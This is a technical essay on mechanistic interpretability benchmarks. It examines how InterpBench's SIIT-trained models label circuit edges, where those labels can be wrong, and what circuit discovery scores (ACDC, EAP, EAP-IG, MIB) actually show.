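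| Input 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base 0, 1 with Q from source 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labellings differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no ordinary input produces. An interchange intervention does produce this case, so a single swap could rule out at least one of them, but the search for labellings used no swaps. IIA is stricter and ruled out all but four of the 56 candidate formulas in this network, though it did not narrow them to one.

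Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique. One pragmatic answer is that several explanations can be good enough if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria for those who want a single explanation, including a causal justification for every component the explanation leaves out. The strictness loss is an attempt to build that justification into the network. The pragmatic answer isn't enough for a benchmark, because the score depends on there being one right explanation.

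### When the search for an alignment is too free

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons. Other methods use an alignment map to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and then convert back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, the test is uninformative, because any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it.

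The theorem's main remaining conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The theorem holds under these conditions because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Since the map is unrestricted, it can convert that combination back into whichever activation makes the network give the desired answer, so the map performs the computation that we credit to the network.

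Experiments showed that such maps can be learned. On the IOI task, flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, they exceeded 80% on random networks. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect IIA in a 410-million-parameter model only after the model had learned the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They call the construction in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and when they tested a learned IOI map on names it had not seen in training, IIA was low. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one defence against such overfitting.

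Another defence is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this restriction as a question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its example is a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let the model write "is" when its number signal is negative and "are" when it is positive. The number signal is −1 for any singular subject, and the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Suppose we swap the activation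 along the direction halfway between these two signals, from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence. Half of the gender difference of 6 is added to the number signal, which rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb, even though the model never uses it to choose the verb.

They found real cases of this in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

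In an earlier dispute about a similar effect, Makelov and colleagues argued that such swaps can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions the model normally ignores isn't inherently a problem, and that the resulting explanations still predict and control behaviour. That reply is somewhat persuasive if the goal is to steer a model, but much less so if the goal is to identify the mechanism it normally uses.

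### What a fixed alignment rules out

SIIT avoids most of this. The researcher chooses the alignment before training and always swaps whole components, so there is no learned map that could do the computation itself and no way to pick out a misleading direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried the closest equivalent on the equality task, swapping groups of neurons without changing coordinates, and it generally gave the lowest IIA of the methods they compared. We would expect a strict test to give low scores on a network that, unlike one made with SIIT, had not been trained until it passed.

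A fixed alignment also removes much of the choice between circuits. If swapping an aligned component changes the answer, any circuit that predicts the effects of swaps has to include that component. The circuit can leave out the off-circuit components if swapping them in any combination changes nothing. This settles which components belong in the circuit, except for aligned components with no effect, such as those in the copying model. It may still be unclear which edges between the components are real.

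We can be less sure what each component computes. A shorter algorithm that treats several planted steps as one will also pass, which is harmless because it only leaves out detail. A more serious problem is that work can shift between aligned components. The network in which A copies the number and B does the whole test would pass every check that SIIT makes. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models on parts of a component's activations instead of whole heads. That would limit where in its output a component can store a variable, but A could still store the number there instead of the remainder. Training would also have to penalise A for giving different outputs on 4 and 7, which have the same remainder.

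## Do the planted components settle which edges are real?

SIIT replaces the outputs of whole components, both in training and in its tests. But InterpBench grades discovery methods on edges, so it needs a label for every connection between two components. A component's output usually reaches several later components, and replacing it changes what all of them receive. This can show that the component matters, but not which of its edges carried the effect.

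### Where the edge labels come from

The edge labels come from the planted circuit, not from measurements of the trained network. Compiling a Tracr program determines which component writes each variable and which reads it, and the alignment maps each compiled component to one in the trained network. Gupta and colleagues describe these circuits as known "by construction", and they mention no step that checks a label by intervening on the edge itself. The label file they published for the cascade model stores a small graph of nodes and outgoing edges.

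In the model that computes fractions of "x", the planted edges run from the input to the marking MLP, from the MLP to the averaging head, and from the head to the output.

The network has 54 edges, counting the input and output as nodes along with the four heads and one MLP in each of its two layers. If the eight off-circuit components are inert, the 48 edges that touch them can't matter. That leaves six edges among the input, the MLP, the head and the output. The labels include the three in the chain and exclude the three shortcuts (input to head, input to output, and MLP to output).

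The benchmark's other circuits are mostly small too. AgenticInterpBench, a 2026 dataset on Hugging Face, describes the role of each component in 84 of them. These circuits have 163 components in total, an average of 1.94, and the largest has ten. If every circuit were a chain, the collection would have only 79 edges between aligned components. Most edge labels therefore follow from knowing which components belong to the circuit, which leaves doubt only about the few edges among the aligned components, the input and the output.

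### What a simple chain settles

Suppose component A feeds component B, and B feeds the output. The labels exclude a direct edge from A to the output. We can test this by patching that edge, so that the output receives A's value from the source input while B still receives A's value from the base input.

Suppose for now that only A and B reach the output. B's variable determines the answer, so the earlier guarantee about zero IIT loss applies, with B as the aligned component and A as everything else. If IIA is perfect on every ordered pair of inputs, patching the direct edge from A to the output still gives the correct answer for the base, so that edge has no effect for any value that A actually takes. The edge from A to B must be real, because swapping A changes the answer and the only remaining route is through B.

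In a chain like this, tests on components settle the edges without patching a single one.

### When the token's own vector joins in

A transformer's output also receives the token's original vector through the residual stream, and with this extra route the argument can fail.

Suppose the high-level model copies the input into A's variable, copies A's variable into B's, and outputs B's value. In the network, A and B both copy the input token directly, and the output is A + B minus the token's value. The base input is 2 and the source input is 6.

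| Run on the base input | A | B | Token | Output | Output of the planted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swap A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Swap B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch the edge from A to B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Patch the edge from A to the output | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If the off-circuit components write nothing, the IIT, strictness and behaviour losses are all zero. But B never reads A, so the labelled edge from A to B has no effect. Swapping A affects the output only through the direct edge between them, which the labels exclude.

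Swapping A and B together would expose the fault, since the output would be 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 instead of 6. In a network that only adds up contributions, training on this joint swap would fix the fault. Swapping B alone would have to give the same output as swapping both, so A's direct contribution couldn't vary with the input. But SIIT picks only one high-level variable to swap at a time.

There is no evidence that any benchmark model works this way. The three contributions would have to balance exactly, and it is easier for training to make the output ignore the token's original vector. Still, perfect IIA and SIIA scores can't rule out such a balance.

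### One variable, two heads

A different problem arises when the alignment assigns one variable to several components. Suppose it assigns a variable x to two heads, and the network adds their outputs. One head can carry all of x while the other writes 0, or each can carry half. Training swaps both heads together because x is aligned with the pair. The table again uses 2 as the base and 6 as the source.

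| What the heads write | Output, no swap | Output, both swapped | Output, first head swapped | Output, second head swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 and x | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| x/2 and x/2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

All three networks pass, since IIT uses only the joint swap. The strictness loss doesn't distinguish them either, because it never swaps an aligned component. If the benchmark labels both heads' edges to the output as real, the labels fit the network that splits x evenly. In the other two, a method that correctly finds the only active edge gets a recall of 50%, because it finds half of the labelled edges.

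The Tracr-based models avoid this because each compiled head has exactly one counterpart, but the IOI model does not. Its simplified circuit has a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head in sequence, and the alignment assigns each of them a whole layer of four heads. Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they label the edges between these layers. If they connect every head in one layer to every head in the next, as Conmy and colleagues did with classes of heads in GPT-2 small, each pair of consecutive layers gets 16 labelled edges. If only one head in each layer performs the computation, only one of those 16 edges is real.

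The published effects don't show whether any of those heads are idle. The weakest in-circuit component of the IOI model has an effect of 0.48, which would suggest that none are idle if each component were a single head. But the quartiles are consistent with there being only four measurements, so each component may be a whole layer.

Even when both heads are active, separate scores for their edges can mislead. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, analyse two edges that enter the same component. For small changes, the joint effect of patching both edges differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately:

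> Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

Here Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes that the two patches make to the component's input, and Q contains the second derivatives of the task's metric with respect to that input. The network that splits x evenly is an example, with squared error as the metric and the output as the receiving node. Patching one edge shifts the output by 2, for an error of 4. Patching both shifts it by 4, for an error of 16. A method that adds up scores for single edges would estimate 8, half of the joint effect. The formula gives the missing 8 as 2 × 2 × 2, since the second derivative of a squared error is 2.

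### Query, key and value inputs

An attention head has three inputs (query, key and value), and SIIT doesn't constrain which of them carries a variable. Suppose A marks certain positions, and a later head has to compute whether any position is marked. The head can attend evenly to all positions and copy the marks, so any total above zero means yes. In this design, A feeds the head's value input.

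Alternatively, the head can attend to the marked positions, or to a start token if there are none. It then copies a 1 from every ordinary position and a 0 from the start token. In this design, A feeds the key input, which determines where the head attends. Swapping A or the head gives the same answers in both designs, so the training doesn't favour either one.

The discovery methods that Gupta and colleagues tested distinguish between a head's query, key and value inputs. To make the comparison fair, Gupta and colleagues merge the three into one head before scoring, both in the circuit that a method finds and in the labels. If a method keeps only a head's query, they count the whole head as found. This is right given what the training constrains, but it means that the benchmark can't be used to test claims about how a head uses its input.

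Merging also changes the result expected by chance. A merged edge into a head is kept if any of its three original connections is kept, while an edge into an MLP has only one original connection. A method that kept each original connection independently with a probability of 10% would therefore keep 27.1% of the merged edges into heads and 10% of the edges into MLPs.

A circuit that consists of a single MLP in the first layer has two labelled edges, one from the input to the MLP and one from the MLP to the output. In a two-layer network, 28 of the other 52 edges lead into heads. If a method scores the original connections at random, and each edge into a head takes the highest score of the three connections merged into it, a labelled edge outranks an edge into a head only a quarter of the time and any other unlabelled edge half the time. The expected AUROC is then (28 × 0.25 + 24 × 0.5) /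 52, or about 0.37, so 0.5 is better than chance for such circuits. Many of the benchmark's circuits are of this kind, and 120 of the 163 components in AgenticInterpBench are MLPs.

### States that only an edge patch creates

Patching an edge can also put the network into a state that swapping a component never produces. This happens when the sender has more than one route to the output, because the patch changes one route and leaves the others unchanged.

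Suppose B reads A as planned, and a later off-circuit MLP, D, reads A, B and the token's original vector. D writes A − B when B matches the token, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs B + D. As before, every component copies a number, the base is 2 and the source is 6.

| Run on the base input | A, as D receives it | B | Token | D writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
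| Swap A | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Swap B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Swap D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch the edge from A to D | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

D writes 0 in every run that SIIT makes, so all three losses are zero. Swapping A never triggers D, because B changes along with A and no longer matches the token. Only the edge patch combines a new value of A with the old value of B, so the joint swap of A and B that exposed the earlier fault would miss this one.

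It is harder to argue that this edge's label is wrong. On ordinary inputs D contributes nothing, much like a dormant backup, so a description of the network's normal mechanism can leave it out. But ACDC tests edges by patching them, which could show that the edge from A to D changes the answer. ACDC would then keep the edge, and the benchmark would count that as an error. ACDC also leaves its earlier patches in place as it works backwards, so it runs the network in increasingly mixed states.

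Training neither rewards nor penalises what D does in such a state. An off-circuit component with very small outgoing weights would have little effect in any state, so it is encouraging that the strictness loss shrank some of these components' outputs. But the published effects all come from replacing whole components, so they can't show how common this behaviour is.

### A labelled component that does nothing

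The copying model (case 8) has an in-circuit component whose effect under interchange interventions is 0.00. The effects of its aligned components range from 0 to 1, with quartiles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, as they would for two components with effects of 0 and 1. So the circuit probably has two components, one of which has no effect.

The component is probably idle because the compiled circuit contains a step that makes no difference, which training reproduced correctly. This model had to reach an IIA of 100% before training stopped, and validation should have sampled the idle component often. If swapping its counterpart in the compiled network changed the answer, the trained network would have failed those tests. Such a step wouldn't be surprising in a program that only copies its input, since the residual stream carries the original token anyway.

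If this is right, the labels include the component's edges because the compiler created the component, even though no relevant information passes through it. To fix this, one would have to simplify the high-level model before training rather than improve the alignment. This would mean swapping each of the model's variables and removing those that never affect the answer.

The downloadable model may not be the one that Gupta and colleagues measured. They list a strictness weight of 0.4 for the copying model, but the metadata from Arcuschin give 0.7, along with other settings from the later recipe. If the idle step comes from the compiled program, the retrained model should have it too.

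### Labels that are too wide and labels that miss a path

These faults affect a method's score differently. If the labels are too wide and include an idle edge, as with the inactive head in a pair or the idle step in the copying model, a correct method loses recall for leaving that edge out. If the labels miss an edge that the network uses, such as the direct edge from A to the output in the A + B − token example, a correct method appears to report a false edge.

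Because the circuits are so sparse, labels that include an idle edge lower the AUROC much more than labels that miss a real one. In the network with 54 edges, the labels include three, and a perfect method would rank every active edge above every idle one. If one of the three labelled edges is idle, it ties with the 51 edges outside the circuit, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83. If all three are active but the labels miss one real path, the AUROC is at worst 0.98, because only one of the 51 excluded edges can rank above the labelled ones.

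The A + B − token network has both faults. It uses five of the six edges among the input, A, B and the output, but not the labelled edge from A to B. If a perfect method gave all five active edges the same score, its AUROC would be 0.80, which someone comparing methods could easily mistake for a weakness in the method.

The errors can also spread to methods that learn from the labels. Tan and colleagues train a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, on the benchmark's circuits and use it to predict the edges in unseen models. If the labels regularly include idle edges, the network could learn to include them too, and it would score well on other models whose labels have the same fault.

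### Aligning each variable with one component

The simplest fix for the two-head problem is to assign each variable to a single component. Anders and Garriga-Alonso do this for their hand-written algorithms, assigning each step to one head or one MLP. In the IOI model, the other three heads in each layer would then be off-circuit, and the strictness loss would penalise them for carrying part of the variable.

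This is harder when the circuit comes from an ordinary language model. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask whether SIIT could fine-tune GPT-2 small until the known IOI circuit accounts for nearly all of its performance on the IOI task. But they point out that several heads in that circuit share a role. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (the layer, then the head), for example, both attend to the previous token. One would have to either write a separate variable for each head, which requires knowing how the role is split between them, or train one head to perform the whole role.

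Another option is to keep the shared variable and merge its components when scoring, as Gupta and colleagues already do with queries, keys and values. The IOI model would then have one edge between consecutive aligned layers instead of up to 16. The benchmark would be coarser, but its scores would no longer depend on details that training never fixed.

### Training on edges

A more direct remedy is to extend the strictness loss from components to edges. Training would pick a random set E of edges that the labels exclude, patch them with values from the source, and require the correct answer for the base:

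> Edge strictness loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, E ← s) ), summed over all pairs (b, s)

This would catch both of the excluded edges in the examples. Patching the edge from A to the output in the A + B − token network gives 6 instead of 2, and so does patching the edge from A to D in the other network. It wouldn't catch idle labelled edges. Catching those would also require patching an edge inside the circuit, making the same change in the high-level model, and comparing the answers. In the A + B − token network, patching the edge from A to B should give 6, but it gives 2. Neither loss helps with two heads that share a variable, because the high-level model has no edge for half a variable.

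Each of these losses would need only one more patched run per update, though the run is more complicated than a swap because different components must receive different versions of the residual stream. The number of combinations is a bigger problem, because the fraction network has only 255 non-empty subsets of off-circuit components but about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ subsets of its 51 excluded edges.

Random sampling doesn't need to visit every subset. A fault that appears whenever one particular edge is patched would show up in half of the draws, though faults that depend on a specific combination would show up much less often. Time already limited the original method, since Gupta recalls that getting it to work on Tracr programs took "way too long".

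Measuring the edges in the existing models would take less compute than retraining them. Patching each of the 54 edges on 10,000 pairs of inputs takes 540,000 runs of a tiny network. The benchmark could publish these effects beside the labels and exclude models where the effects clearly contradict the labels. People who extend the collection already need to filter models in some way. Tan and colleagues used SIIT to train 30 additional candidates and kept only the eight that passed their reconstruction check.

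### Removing the edges from the architecture

Training can weaken an edge on the inputs it samples, but the architecture can rule the edge out entirely. A component writes to the residual stream through one matrix, and a later component reads from it through another. If the product of the two matrices is zero, nothing passes directly between the components, whatever the input or type of ablation. Compiled Tracr networks have this property because each variable has its own dimensions.

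Sparse weights are one way to know which edges are real in a network trained by gradient descent. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero and each neuron has only a few connections. The sparsity made circuits smaller and easier to read but didn't determine them in advance, so the researchers pruned the trained models to find the circuit for each task. For a benchmark, one could use the planted graph to choose which weights are zero before training, then use IIT to make the network use the remaining edges. It would be enough to cut the edges from off-circuit components to the circuit and the output, along with any shortcuts inside the circuit that aren't in the planted graph. The off-circuit components could still read from the residual stream and compute something, which would make them more realistic distractors.

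This needs a wider residual stream than the present models have. In the smallest ones, the stream is only four numbers wide, which leaves little space for separate channels. Any final normalisation would also have to be removed, because its rescaling would let one channel affect the others.

It would also make the benchmark too easy for some methods. Tan and colleagues adapt PGExplainer to score edges from features of the transformer's parameters, and a score based on parameters could just pick out the zeros. Rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would make the individual weight matrices look dense without changing what the network computes. But the products would still be zero, so a method that multiplied the matrices could recover the planted graph without running the network.

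## What do circuit discovery scores on these models show?

In the first comparison of circuit discovery methods on InterpBench, in 2024, ACDC ranked at or near the top. In 2025, a second benchmark tested other methods on a single SIIT model, and the method that measures each edge's effect most directly scored worse than random guessing.

### Four ways to score an edge

- **ACDC**, as described earlier, patches edges one at a time and drops those with little effect.
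- **Subnetwork probing (SP)** uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each component, with a penalty for keeping many. A second version learns a mask for each edge.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates what patching each edge would do from gradients, without patching anything.
- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** does the same but averages the gradient over several points between the base input and the source input.

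EAP's estimate for one edge is a product of two vectors:

> EAP score = Δ · g

Δ is the change the patch would make to the value the edge carries. The gradient g is the rate at which the task's metric changes with the receiving component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all edges at once, whereas exact edge patching needs a separate run for each edge. The estimate is good when Δ is small or the metric is nearly linear between the two inputs.

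Two methods share the name EAP-IG. One moves the input embeddings step by step from base to source, and the other moves a component's activations. Gupta and colleagues cite the work that introduced the activation version, and use ten steps. Several later papers use the name for the input version, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones.

### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models. Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps, so they varied it and computed one AUROC per method and model. The table compares ACDC with the others. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

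| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

Most clearly, plain EAP did badly. The scores also showed a new gap between ACDC and component-level SP, which Conmy and colleagues had found about equally good on a handful of tasks.

The scoring could account for part of that gap, but it lowers AUROC too little to explain a large difference on circuits this small. Component-level SP doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if both of its ends are found. In the network that computes fractions of "x", a perfect choice of components would therefore include the three shortcuts along with the three planted edges. The AUROC would still be 0.97, because the other 48 edges rank below all six.

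The paper names a U-test, but its published p-values fit a paired signed-rank test. A U-test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, and with 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7, not the published 0.028. A signed-rank test compares the methods model by model, which is better here because every method ran on the same models. With 16 models, the smallest p-value it can give is 0.00003. This is the published value for edge-level SP against EAP, so edge-level SP presumably did better than EAP on all 16.

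The scores suggest that ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-level SP did about equally well on these tasks, component-level SP did worse, and EAP did worst. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference between them isn't significant, but this is too strong. The effect size between ACDC and EAP-IG is slightly larger than the one between ACDC and edge-level SP, a difference they do count as significant. They also made ten pairwise comparisons, and at the usual corrected threshold of 0.005, the difference between ACDC and edge-level SP isn't significant either.

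The sixteen models may also amount to fewer than sixteen independent tests, since about half of the circuits appear to have only one component. In the model that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, every method except EAP unexpectedly beat ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### An exact method below chance

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares discovery methods mainly on ordinary language models. They also included an IOI model they trained with SIIT, the only model on which they score methods against known edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the resulting scores, but the score for exact edge patching comes from Mueller and colleagues.

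| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| EAP with interchange interventions | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching's AUROC of 0.28 means that an edge in the circuit outranks an edge outside it only 28% of the time. This is strange, because EAP scored 0.73 and it only approximates what exact edge patching measures.

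The random score of 0.44 is less puzzling because it could easily be due to chance. A six-layer network with four heads and one MLP per layer has 460 edges. If 40 of them belong to the circuit, scoring the edges at random will typically give a result about 0.05 away from 0.5, and if only five do, about 0.13 away. A result of 0.28 would be very unlikely by chance with 40 edges in the circuit, but not with five.

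MIB offers two reasons for the low score. Exact patching takes a lot of compute, so it was run on few examples, and it tests edges one at a time, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination.

Both are real weaknesses, but neither would normally push a score below 0.5. Using few examples adds noise, and noise makes a ranking more random. Testing edges singly can give a redundant edge an effect of zero, but that only ties it with the idle edges outside the circuit. To see what a score of 0.28 requires, suppose every edge outside the circuit scores zero. Let t be the share of circuit edges that score above zero and b the share that score below it, with the rest tied at zero:

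> AUROC = t + (1 − t − b) / 2

| Circuit edges above zero | Tied at zero | Below zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.625 |
| 0% | 56% | 44% | 0.28 |
| 28% | 0% | 72% | 0.28 |

On these assumptions, at least 44% of the circuit's edges must rank below edges that do nothing.

Some evidence also suggests that the shortage of examples isn't the main cause. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ablates each of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 directly, using 200 examples per circuit instead of the 600 used for the gradient methods. The absolute scores aren't comparable, but the circuits ranked in the same order. Exact ablation can therefore work with a modest sample, at least in GPT-2, though this doesn't establish how many examples the SIIT model needs.

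### Untested explanations

Signed scores could produce such a result. Suppose the metric is the right name's lead over the wrong one, and a method ranks edges by how much patching them reduces that lead. An edge that supports the right answer might score 3, while an idle edge scores 0. An edge that opposes the right answer might score −1, because patching it increases the lead. It would then rank below the idle edges even though it is part of the mechanism. Ranking by absolute value would put it near the top.

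This would fit the number, since reversing the whole ranking would turn 0.28 into 0.72, almost exactly EAP's score. It could also be related to the small sample, since Arad and colleagues report that one team in their shared task found edges whose EAP-IG scores were positive in some samples and negative in others.

But EAP estimates the same signed quantity, and it did not score below chance. For signs to explain the difference, the two methods would have to handle them differently, or EAP's estimates would have to have wrong signs that happened to help. A sign error throughout the exact method's code is also unlikely, because the same method did very well on GPT-2 when MIB ranked methods by how much their circuits improved performance.

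Another possible explanation is that the labels are too wide. An alignment that assigns a variable to a whole layer can label edges from heads that do nothing. Those edges would tie with the idle ones outside the circuit, which would pull the score towards 0.5 but no lower. Something else would have to push them to the bottom, for example if off-circuit edges had small positive effects and the idle labelled edges had none. Training makes this rather unlikely, because the strictness loss suppresses off-circuit components and does not act on idle aligned ones. The score of 0.81 is also hard to get if most of the labelled edges are idle, because by the formula above, with no circuit edges below zero, 62% of them must rank above the rest.

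Nobody appears to have tested either explanation. Both tests would take little compute on a network this size. A researcher could re-rank the edges by absolute effect, then patch each labelled edge on several thousand pairs of inputs to see which edges are idle and which have negative scores. Until someone does this, the result is not evidence against exact patching in general.

ACDC's strong results in 2024 are a further reason for caution. ACDC also patches edges exactly, but it leaves earlier patches in place. If either of two edges can compensate for the loss of the other, ACDC removes one and then keeps the other as essential, whereas exact edge patching gives both a score of zero. Arad and colleagues list no ACDC score for MIB's model, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

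### Scores since then

The results table for the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition built on MIB, includes the SIIT model but only repeats MIB's baselines for it. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods, and none of the submissions that Arad and colleagues list has a score for this model, so MIB's own results seem to be the only published ones. Work in 2026 has gone back to the original InterpBench collection.

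Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested CircuitLasso on the 16 main models and an IOI task. The method uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge. The method never intervenes on the network and needs no backward pass.

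The score is structural Hamming distance, the number of edge changes needed to turn the proposed circuit into the labelled one. CircuitLasso matched EAP-IG exactly on 11 of the 16 models. Missed edges made up about 72–81% of the errors. Labels that include idle edges would produce such misses, and so would a penalty that removes weak real edges.

The distance is also easy to misread when circuits are small. In the fraction network, a method that returns no edges is three changes from the labels. A method that finds the right components but also adds all three shortcuts has the same distance, although AUROC would clearly distinguish the two.

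A method based only on correlations does surprisingly well here, and SIIT may be part of the reason. The outputs of many off-circuit components hardly vary, so a regression has little to pick up from them. An ordinary language model contains plenty of information that varies with the input without affecting a particular answer, and a regression could wrongly include it in the circuit. Matching EAP-IG on InterpBench is therefore weak evidence that the method would match it on other models.

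In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of the later models to test the scoring itself. Ordinary models have no labels, so researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which they measure by replacing everything outside the circuit and comparing its output with the full model's. Geng and colleagues made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping some of the planted components for others. They then checked whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also reproduced more of the model's answers on new inputs.

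Faithfulness measured with interchange interventions usually ranked the better of two edited circuits higher. It ranked the worse one higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Zero ablation was far less reliable. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements, it scored an edited circuit higher than the planted one in 71.7% of pairs, and these higher-scoring circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. Interchange interventions were also used to decide which circuit was better, so the comparison between types of ablation isn't neutral, but a 61-point loss is too large to dismiss as a technicality.

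Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted component, because keeping only the edges listed in the labels can leave out contributions that keeping whole components preserves. With these extra connections, and with all other signals taken from another input, the ten circuits gave the same answers as the full models 97.33–100% of the time. This tests the off-circuit components jointly by interchange, so it is good evidence that those ten models barely depend on them. It doesn't validate the individual edges, since the circuits needed more connections than the labels list.

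### How natural are the networks?

These scores matter more if SIIT networks resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of the fraction network: one compiled by Tracr, one trained with SIIT, one trained with IIT, and one trained only to give the right answers, which they call "natural". They used KL divergence to measure how far the weight distribution of each of the others was from that of the natural network.

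They also ran ACDC on the different kinds of network at several thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. If accuracy rises and falls at the same thresholds in two networks, the correlation between them is high. The table shows correlations averaged over five tasks.

| Network | Weight divergence from natural | Correlation with natural under ACDC pruning |
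|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are clearly closer to natural ones than compiled networks are. They also seem harder for ACDC, whose edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five tasks. IIT does slightly better than SIIT on both measures. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because IIT leaves the off-circuit components unrestricted, but they warn that the differences are too small to support much of a claim.

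These measurements are weaker evidence of realism than they appear to be. A weight distribution ignores where the weights are, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the network's function without changing the distribution. "Natural" here also means a tiny transformer trained on the same toy task, which is very different from a language model. For these comparisons, Gupta and colleagues trained networks of the same size as the compiled ones, without the spare heads that the benchmark models have. SIIT therefore had few or no spare heads to suppress, although suppressing them is the most unusual thing it does.

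### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models. They suggest that training to 100% IIA and SIIA may have caused these, and that the small gradients could explain why SP and EAP did worse than ACDC.

A classifier with two possible answers illustrates the problem. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 8, giving it a probability of 99.97%. At that point, the cross-entropy loss changes by only about 0.0003 per unit of lead. If patching an edge moves the lead from 8 to −8, the loss rises by 8, but EAP multiplies the change of 16 by this gradient and estimates 0.005. Integrated gradients use the average slope between 8 and −8, about 0.5, and estimate about 8. This fits the 2024 results, where EAP-IG did far better than EAP.

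Small gradients alone don't lower an AUROC, though, because it depends only on the order of the edges. In the example, the same small factor multiplies every edge's score on that input and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when EAP averages over inputs. The gradient is about 140 times as large when the right answer leads by 3 as when it leads by 8, so a few uncertain inputs may determine the ranking. Saturation inside the network can also distort the ranking. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, hardly any gradient flows back through its attention pattern, and the edges that control the pattern get low scores even if they matter.

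The MIB results offer a partial check. MIB measures performance by the difference between two logits, which doesn't flatten out as the network becomes confident. If its gradient methods used the same metric, one source of the problem was absent, and integrated gradients should have helped less. The results roughly match this prediction. The activation version improved on EAP by 0.08, and the input version did slightly worse. The model and task also differed, so this is only suggestive.

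It is also unclear how much SIIT itself contributes to the small gradients. Any network trained to be certain about an easy task has small gradients at its output, so the natural toy networks may have them too. Gupta and colleagues do not report gradients for either kind of network. Language models are often unsure of the next word, so they would have this problem less, and EAP's poor score on InterpBench may understate how well it works on them.

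### Do the rankings carry over to language models?

The advantage of ACDC over EAP mostly carries over to ordinary models. *PAHQ* (2025) reports AUROCs for both methods on three tasks in such models, measured against circuits that people found by hand.

| Task | ACDC | EAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Comparing years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Python documentation strings | 0.95 | 0.83 |

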